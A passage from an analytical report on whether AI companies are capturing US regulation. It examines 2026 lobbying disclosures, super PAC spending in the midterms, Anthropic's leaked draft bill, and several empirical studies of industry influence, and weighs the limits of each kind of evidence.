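| Emery and Faccio | Federal purchases of AI | Contract awards, later price changes and the dates of hires | Some contracts are secret, and some sales go through other suppliers |
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Fees of AI lobbyists after a contact leaves office | Lobbying reports and career histories | Many former officials are salaried staff who earn no separate fees |
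| Luechinger and Moser | Share prices when an AI company hires an official | Exact announcement dates and daily prices | OpenAI was still only planning a stock market listing in July 2026 |

Researchers need enough decisions to study as well as access to them. Suppose officials approve 65% of applications from most companies and favour future employers as much as patent examiners did. A simple comparison would need about 460 decisions on future employers, and as many on other companies, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers release far too few frontier models for CAISI's tests to supply that many. Export licences could, but chipmakers such as Nvidia file most of those applications, so researchers would learn little about OpenAI or Anthropic from them. Federal contracts are a more promising source of evidence on those two companies.

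## Lobbying reports and campaign money

Federal law requires companies and political committees to disclose much of what they spend on influence, so this spending is better documented than favours or career hopes. But the disclosure rules don't cover several things we would need to know to test for regulatory capture.

### What the filings record and omit

An organisation that employs federal lobbyists reports each quarter how much it spent on lobbying, to the nearest $10,000. It names its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to name the officials they met or state whether it wanted a bill to pass. People legally count as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. A former official who mainly advises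 colleagues may therefore never appear in the reports.

Federal reports also leave out most advertising and all lobbying of state governments. That is a large gap for OpenAI, which is promoting its economic proposals mainly in the states because it thinks they have a better chance there, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*.

Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), along with the candidates they spent money to support or oppose. 501(c)(4) nonprofits, named after a section of the tax code, may spend money on elections if that isn't their main activity, and they generally don't have to name their donors. Both of the largest AI networks combine super PACs with such a nonprofit. Committees that work only on state races usually file with the states, so federal totals don't include them.

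Even super PAC spending can be hard to trace. Leading the Future, the network backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept investigation. A watchdog alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules.

### Lobbying by company

OpenAI and Anthropic still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing much faster.

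| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to March | $1.02 million | Nearly double a year earlier |
| OpenAI | April to June | $1.20 million | Up 18% on the previous quarter |
| Anthropic | January to March | $1.56 million | More than four times a year earlier |
| Anthropic | April to June | $1.97 million | Up 26% on the previous quarter |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | Similar to recent years |
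| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | Similar to recent years |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | The most of any Big Tech company |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | About $7.5 million | Up 23% on the previous quarter |

The first-quarter figures come from Michigan Public, and the half-year figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report on Financial Times research. Subtracting the first-quarter figures from the half-year figures gives second-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which match the combined $3.17 million in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the joint figure comes from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

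Nvidia's spending is less certain. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, of which Nvidia's share would be $2.9 million. But Stan reports that Anthropic spent less than $2 million that quarter and that Nvidia spent even less. One count may include fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

Totals for the whole industry depend even more on method. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports $20 million for the first quarter of 2026, but it covers 11 companies and their trade associations.

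Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. In their filings, companies report one sum for all their lobbying and list the subjects, but they don't divide the money among them. Anyone who totals "AI lobbying" must therefore choose a rule, such as counting the entire budget of every organisation that mentions AI, or estimating the share that concerned AI. If a company spent $5 million and listed ten subjects, one of them AI, the first rule would add $5 million to the total, while dividing the money equally among subjects would add $500,000. Such a total can show a trend if the rule stays the same from year to year, but it can't measure exactly what companies spent on AI policy.

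### Who paid for the 2026 campaign

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. It has one super PAC for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission), and a third, added late, for candidates who favour data centres (Building the Future). According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by Molly White, the network had raised $80.8 million by December 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

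The network itself claimed a higher total. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Some of the difference may be pledges, or gifts to its nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors.

Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By October, Citation Needed's *Public First* found only $12.9 million in contributions to the network's three super PACs, although they had spent $23.3 million. The timing of reports may explain part of that gap, but the public can't see who provided much of the money.

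Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* found that the company had forbidden the group to spend the money on election advertisements, which many reporters had assumed it would fund. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic (2026) repeated in July that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election.

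The gifts can still affect elections despite the restriction. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, such a nonprofit must devote less than half of its spending to political activity. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can therefore spend up to about $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Transformer points out that the belief that Anthropic was paying also made the network look stronger.

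Anthropic's employees can give without that restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Transformer's *Anthropic* page lists $5.29 million in employee donations to AI-related political groups and candidates, and all seven candidate campaigns it lists were Democratic.

Meta set up its own committees, including Forge the Future for state races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. In June these two had spent $1.9 million, while two other Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant. Meta and Google both backed a super PAC for California's legislative races. Other money came from You Can Push Back, a group favouring AI regulation and funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

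### Where the money went

The two main networks spent heavily on both parties, but one Democratic primary distorts the totals.

| Spending on federal races | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |
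| Supporting Democrats other than Alex Bores | $10.6 million | $2.4 million |

Public First's spending looks mainly Democratic because of Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress. Excluding spending on him, the network spent almost three times as much supporting Republicans as Democrats. Leading the Future also favoured Republicans, though less strongly. These are Citation Needed's figures, from October for Public First and December for Leading the Future.

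Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from the front of a crowded field at the time and that the attack gave him publicity.

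Leading the Future eventually spent over $8 million against him. Public First spent at least $13 million for him, and Larsen's group spent nearly $2 million. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts total outside spending at more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future defeated its main target despite being outspent, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Other candidates may still have taken the result as a warning about the political risk of writing AI laws. White told Michigan Public before the vote that sending such a warning was one of the super PACs' main aims.

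The networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Several campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Democrats took both houses of Congress in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped them, and that groups favouring faster AI development gained little from their spending.

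| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | None | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None | Flint lost |
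| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | None | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd | None | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | None | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Some of this money, including the sums for Buckhout, Marques and Ricketts, went into primaries, so the results are a poor measure of what it achieved in November. The South Carolina race is a clearer failure. Annie Andrews attacked her opponent, Graham, over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by more than four points in a strongly Republican state. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

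A super PAC can advertise a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If each favourite had a 95% chance of winning and each candidate in a competitive race had a 50% chance, Fairshake's candidates would win about 79 of those 92 races on average, or 86%, even if its money had no effect.

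### Hedging or a shared programme

A donor who gives to both parties may be hedging or trying to build support for one policy. A hedging donor would give to whoever holds power or is likely to win, and change recipients as the odds change. A donor promoting a policy would support its backers and spend against its opponents, whichever party they belong to.

Spending on safe seats looks like hedging. It can't change a result that is already certain, so it is more likely meant to win goodwill. Leading the Future also sent $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). An equal split makes sense for a donor who doesn't know which party will be in power.

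But Leading the Future's money didn't move towards Democrats as their prospects improved. Between a July snapshot, Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the December totals, the network added $9.5 million in support for Republicans and $3.4 million for Democrats. Graham accounts for $5.2 million of the Republican money. Without her, the split was $4.3 million to $3.4 million, which is close to even but still not a shift towards the likely winners. The companies' hiring of Democrats before the election, described earlier, is better evidence of hedging than this campaign money.

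The network promised to help Republicans and Democrats who were committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase that NOTUS, a news site, calls a euphemism for blocking state enforcement. This stated criterion supports the idea of a shared programme. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors fund candidates who champion their cause "regardless of political affiliation", and so drown out the public. The center, which campaigns for stricter election finance laws, puts the donors' gifts to super PACs and nonprofits at more than $180 million.

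Leading the Future's choice of targets only partly fits that reading. It attacked Bores, who had written a state AI law, but spent nothing against Republicans, several of whom also opposed overriding state laws. It also treated the parties differently from place to place. In Texas, it had backed only Republicans by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Most plausibly, the programme determines who is eligible for support, while safety and political power influence who receives it.

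Public First's spending also looks strategic. According to The Spokesman-Review, its first advertisements praised Marsha Blackburn, a Republican candidate for governor of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety, and Ricketts for supporting controls on chip exports to China. The network emphasised a different part of its programme for each candidate. The candidates on Transformer's list of Anthropic employees' donations were all Democrats, so the network's advertisements for Republicans probably don't just reflect its supporters' preferences.

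Neither reading shows that the parties are interchangeable. Leading the Future spent money in 50 of about 470 House and Senate races. If it chose candidates who agreed with it, they would agree with one another even if their parties were far apart. Groups sceptical of AI treated the parties differently, spending $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

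### Rivals on opposite sides

The New York primary is strong evidence that the companies don't act as a single political bloc. OpenAI's president and investors paid for one side, while Anthropic's chief executive and employees helped pay for the other. Companies that agreed on policy would have had little reason to spend more than $21 million on opposing advertisements.

The networks also took opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First supported a Republican. Given Anthropic's Democratic hires, one might have expected the reverse. But the networks were less directly opposed than their spending totals suggest, because Public First also spent $740,000 against another Republican in the district, so it was at least partly trying to choose the Republican nominee.

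Critics can reply that both camps accept that companies should help write the rules and disagree only about which rules would suit them. Citation Needed notes suggestions that Anthropic's policies would benefit its business. That suspicion is reasonable, but it describes competing attempts at capture rather than a coordinated one.

### Companies that draft the law

Companies can influence a bill by offering legislators the text, even if they haven't helped elect them. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the leading bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block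 a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

In July, Anthropic had publicly called for independent evaluation of models, civil penalties for unsafe practices, and a way for governments to slow or block a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophic harm. The leaked draft included a power to block models, so it didn't directly contradict that position. But if the government had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it would struggle to act on a serious but uncertain risk. Anthropic could argue that a court should check such a drastic power because officials might otherwise use it against a company they disliked. Its conflicts with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department give it a reason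 to want that protection, whether or not the public would benefit.

The draft also brings Anthropic a little closer to Leading the Future on federal preemption. When Anthropic first donated to Public First Action, the group opposed freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". That position leaves room for Congress to override some state laws in exchange for setting national rules. The two sides would still disagree about how strict those rules should be.

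The leak shows that Anthropic tried to influence Congress, but not that it succeeded. It records what the company wanted before legislators decided, so if Congress later passes a law with the same unusual provisions, researchers can ask whether the sponsors held those views before they saw the draft. The lobbying reports alone show little more than how much Anthropic spent and which subjects it discussed.

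OpenAI has published ambitious policy ideas, including tax reform and a four-day working week. Axios suggests that companies can propose such things knowing that Congress probably won't act, and still claim to have warned Washington. Publishing them may therefore be an easy way to look responsible. Lehane gave another reason to expect limited influence, saying that politicians usually follow voters and move quickly when opinion changes.

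### Why spending doesn't measure influence

Companies often spend more on lobbying when they are losing, so the biggest spenders may be those with the most to fear rather than the most control. POGO links the rise in lobbying to criticism from both parties and the prospect of stricter regulation, and counts at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, yet the government punished Anthropic and not OpenAI in those months.

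Small sums can also matter a great deal. A lobbyist who persuades one committee to change a definition may save a company more than an advertising campaign could. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, told Michigan Public that campaign money helps shape "who is at the table" when Congress writes laws. If so, donors could still influence the agenda after their preferred candidates lose, and a count of election wins and losses would show little of that influence.

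The models of political threats that Dal Bó reviewed imply that money can influence politicians even if it isn't spent. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, and Meta's dormant committees held $65 million in June. But the defeats in November probably made the threat to spend that money less believable.

A better measure would compare what legislators did before and after a super PAC supported them, using similar legislators it did not support as a comparison group. Donors tend to choose people who already agree with them, so a supported legislator's vote for the industry proves little by itself. A change of position soon after the super PAC's spending would be more informative, especially if the legislator's voters opposed the change.

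## Interviews, hearings and coded documents on industry influence

Lobbying reports and campaign accounts show what companies spent, but not what they told officials or whether the officials listened. To study this more directly, a few researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news articles, and read Senate testimony and companies' written comments to regulators.

A company attempts influence when, for example, it asks a senator to drop a clause from a bill. The attempt succeeds if it changes the senator's decision. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, even a successful attempt counts as capture only if the result harms the public. Researchers can observe attempts fairly easily, but to establish success they have to work out what would have happened without the company. Some studies record only what well-placed people believe.

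It also matters whether a study could have found no capture. If researchers count every contact between a company and an official as capture, they will find a lot of it in any industry.

### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed account of how AI companies try to influence American policy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans or people at European organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

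Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, so a policy counts as capture only if it is bad and industry influence helped produce it.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
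| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that can't afford enough computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates |

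Interviewees described several forms of agenda-setting. One said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials can't match their knowledge. Another said that the attention given to chatbots and image generators allows police and military uses of AI to escape scrutiny. Companies also publish their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and interviewees worried that these become the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such self-regulation can often be beneficial.

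Despite all this activity, most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy. Nobody thought that companies were trying to redesign the regulatory institutions themselves, and nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as some financial regulators once did with banks. The method therefore allowed for a finding of no capture, and the experts' opinions largely supported one.

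The experts worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant in a business with "billion-dollar training runs". This is some evidence against the popular theory that large AI companies mainly want regulation to keep small ones out.

The counts measure what interviewees believe companies attempt. People mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that doesn't show how often it worked. The list may also have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues identify none of the interviewees as White House or agency officials, who are best placed to know who first proposed a rule. They also set aside cases in which industry influence might have helped the public, so their study can't show whether the companies' influence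 did more harm than good overall.

The experts also disagreed about what the public interest is. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews. Two people could therefore agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether the result was capture.

The interviews took place a year before Trump's second term began. Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and technology investors had not yet taken posts in the White House. The interviewees might answer differently now. Some expected the revolving door to speed up once the government began to regulate AI. Companies went on to hire many former Biden officials without waiting for binding federal rules, so they evidently had other reasons for hiring them.

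### Capture counted in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted signs of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 "mechanisms" in five categories, ranging from bribery and lobbying to exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers then read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw, for a final total of 249 instances.

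The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and used them to test and refine the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. A Google News search for these periods returned 24,629 results, which the team narrowed to 181 relevant Reuters articles before taking a sample.

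The most common mechanisms were forms of what the team calls "discourse and epistemic influence", meaning efforts to shape what people know and say about AI. "Elusion of law", which covers breaking or stretching the laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, was second. About half of the articles also contained an argument that could justify lighter regulation. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that there is too much red tape (15). The team also tracked officials who repeated industry's arguments, most often about economic competitiveness. This may reflect successful influence, but most politicians cared about competitiveness long before AI companies raised it.

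The results depend heavily on where the articles came from.

| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that reported lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that reported a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Articles labelled "no capture" | Label not applicable | 15% |

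Lobbying appears in 40% of the forum group because the researchers there were interested in corporate influence and shared articles about it. It is nearly absent from the Reuters group. Companies lobbied just as much in both cases, but Reuters didn't report on it often because lobbying is routine and mostly private. A count of news articles is therefore a poor guide to which mechanisms companies use most.

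Applying the list also took a lot of judgement. Before they compared notes, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, had at least one in common in another 44, and had none in common in the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is an accepted method, and it removed some plain mistakes, but a different pair of readers could well have reached a different total.

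The study labelled 11 articles "no capture". An article was unlikely to get that label, because the list of mechanisms includes lobbying, political donations and public complaints about unfair rules, whether or not they achieved anything. Failed lobbying against a law would still count. A report that a regulator had fined a company for breaching privacy law could also count, as an instance of disregarding the law, although such a fine is the opposite of what capture theory predicts. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure the extent of capture and can't link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore needs other evidence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* also says that the team cannot draw a causal relationship between attempts at capture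 and citizens' loss of influence.

The choice of events limits what we can learn from the study about the United States. The search covered American AI policy only in months when something important was happening in Europe or at a summit, so it missed the 2025 fight in Congress over state AI laws and everything that happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Summits also bring executives and ministers together to talk about investment and competition in front of reporters, which probably raises the number of articles with pro-industry arguments. A sample from ordinary months would have given the team a baseline for comparison.

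The average rose from about two mechanisms per article around the first two summits to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have been trying harder to influence policy, but reporters also had more deregulation to write about because Trump had just returned to office and revoked Biden's order.

### Senators and their witnesses

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings were one of the places where Congress first formed its views on AI. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses into themes, a few lines at a time. Both company witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must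 lead its development because they carry American values.

Leach argues that these beliefs make strict regulation seem pointless or unpatriotic, and that senators adopted them from the industry, sometimes without the qualifications. For example, Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said that the pause in AI development some experts wanted was not going to happen.

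The order of events doesn't always fit this account. Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Some of the optimism also came from outside the companies. The largest estimate of AI's value, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

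The witness list was also more mixed than Leach's description of participants who "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" suggests. In Leach's appendix, eight of the 21 witnesses belong purely to the technology industry, and three of those ran small companies that took part in a hearing on election deepfakes. Another five had partial or past ties to the industry, but these included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, who both came to warn senators about it. Three more witnesses represented news and broadcasting companies, which disagree with AI developers over copyright.

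Leach's method shows that senators and executives used the same language. It can't show who persuaded whom, because senators could have picked up these ideas from newspapers, their staff or earlier debates about the internet. It was also unlikely to find an absence of influence, because Leach looked for shared beliefs and did not count statements that contradicted them. Leach's title describes the beliefs as misunderstandings, but if some of them are true, senators may have accepted them for good reasons. AI has advanced enough since 2023 that at least the claims of large benefits are less speculative than they were.

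The hearings did not lead to the licensing system that Altman, the most prominent company witness, requested at the first of them. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who wanted lighter regulation, did somewhat better. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and Common Wealth reads Biden's executive order as taking a similar approach. But the White House wrote that order, not the subcommittee, and several of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had been pushing for the same approach in many other places. Finding out whether her testimony or the companies' other efforts influenced the order would require records from inside the White House.

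### What companies tell regulators in writing

Before a federal agency issues a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them. Critics worry about what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which a wealthy industry gains control of the decision by sending more technical material than officials and other groups can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) looked for signs of this in the comments on AI policy.

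They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, all of which had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings from the 13,698 comments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find every source the comments cited, checked a sample by hand, and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Then they compared kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

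Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university's cited nearly ten and a civil society group's about nine. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence.

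They also expected companies to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in public health consultations. About half of the business comments did so, but this was not reliably different from the rate for other groups. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. But nearly two-thirds of the businesses' own research that they cited had not been peer reviewed, a higher share than for universities.

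Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. Anyone who read only the comments signed by OpenAI or Google would therefore miss part of the industry's case.

This study tested for information capture and found none in one channel. The result agrees with the interviews, in which only one expert thought companies were overloading officials with information. But the result has limits. Holding comment length constant makes the comparison fair, but it also hides any advantage companies gain from writing more. A frontier AI company's most valuable information, such as test results or training details, is often unpublished, and a comment can describe it without citing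 anything. The business group also includes companies from every sector, many of which buy AI rather than develop it.

Tran and colleagues could not measure whether comments changed policy, since many of the 40 proposals had not yet led to a regulation. They report that in research on other subjects, early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others over final rules, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that they did. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love explains as a way to protect the rule in court. An official may therefore answer a company's argument at length without intending to accept it.

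### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Companies can also influence regulation through the way they build and test their products. Yew and Judge (2025) describe two such tactics in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. A company can argue that a technique such as encryption means its data no longer counts as personal, and that privacy law therefore doesn't apply. Or it can cite its own safety work as a reason for the government to rely on voluntary standards. Yew and Judge compare the second tactic to backburning, in which firefighters use a controlled burn to stop a larger fire.

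Their examples come from the companies' own statements. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had told the federal government that it should help develop these immature tests. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly argues that companies persuaded the government to follow industry's expertise on safety, and that large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047 even though it applied to very few models.

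Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety techniques are ineffective, or that companies adopt them only to avoid regulation. Amodei's argument could be correct, since a law that requires a bad test may be worse than no law. But the argument also suits a company that would have to comply, and he could make the same statement whether it was correct or merely convenient. It is more useful to check whether a company supports making its own voluntary practices compulsory once they are established. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, as its public proposals and leaked draft bill showed.

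One of their examples comes closer than the others to showing a successful attempt at influence. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to make clear that its AI Act would not cover open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. The final law largely does this, exempting AI systems released under open-source licences apart from high-risk systems and a few other kinds.

We don't know whether Google's request led to the open-source exemption, because others wanted it too, including European companies. Some of the experts interviewed described how Cédric O, a former French minister, joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from some of the Act's requirements. In the same submission, Google also asked for the law to prioritize techniques that protect privacy, even where these would prevent a company from showing regulators its datasets. The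 final Act has no explicit exemption for such techniques, so the open-source exemption alone doesn't show that Google could generally get what it wanted in Brussels.

Yew and Judge's method explains well how a tactic works, but it can't show that influence is absent. They chose examples that illustrate the tactic, and almost any safety measure could serve as one, because a company can always cite its safety work against a new law. To learn how common the tactic is, someone would have to count, across a full set of company submissions, how often companies cite safety work to oppose rules and how often they cite it to support them.

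There is also a theoretical case that AI is unusually open to capture. According to Dickinson, Thomas Metcalf's article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) points to the speed of innovation, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. These are plausible reasons to expect capture. McCarty's model already covers the knowledge gap, which fast innovation keeps reopening.

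Metcalf's argument concerns how vulnerable AI policy is to capture, so it is not evidence that anyone has attempted capture or succeeded. Industry concentration can also work against capture, because when a few large companies disagree, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, officials can compare their accounts.

### The knowledge that regulators need

The obvious reply to these studies is that officials have to talk to AI companies because the companies know things nobody else does. Wei and colleagues accept this, calling some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise or a clearer view of what companies are doing. Officials seem to agree. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

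Useful information from industry tends to come mixed with lobbying. One interviewee recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They knew the subject well and told Congress things it needed to know, along with points that suited the exchange. An official who refused to listen would have missed the useful information as well as the lobbying.

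This reply is strong on technical questions, such as whether a test can detect a dangerous capability. It is weaker on how much risk the public should accept, because companies have no special knowledge of that and have money at stake in the answer. The reply also depends on companies sharing what they know, but ways in which they manage or withhold information came up in nine of the 17 interviews. Their expertise is therefore as good a reason to require them to disclose more as it is to consult them.

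Most of the remedies Wei and colleagues propose would make officials less dependent on AI companies. They want the government to hire more technical experts and to fully fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. They would give universities their own money and computing power, so that fewer academics have to rely on the industry. They would also involve civil society groups before anyone drafts a bill, since the first draft tends to determine what the argument is about. Ethics offices would need staff who understand AI companies well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

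Most of the experts doubted that making companies disclose more of their lobbying would be enough, and many thought no one could do much about officials who are simply impressed by famous executives. Some remedies also have drawbacks. Consulting more people takes time, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months, and stricter limits on moving between industry and government would keep out some of the specialists the government is trying to hire.

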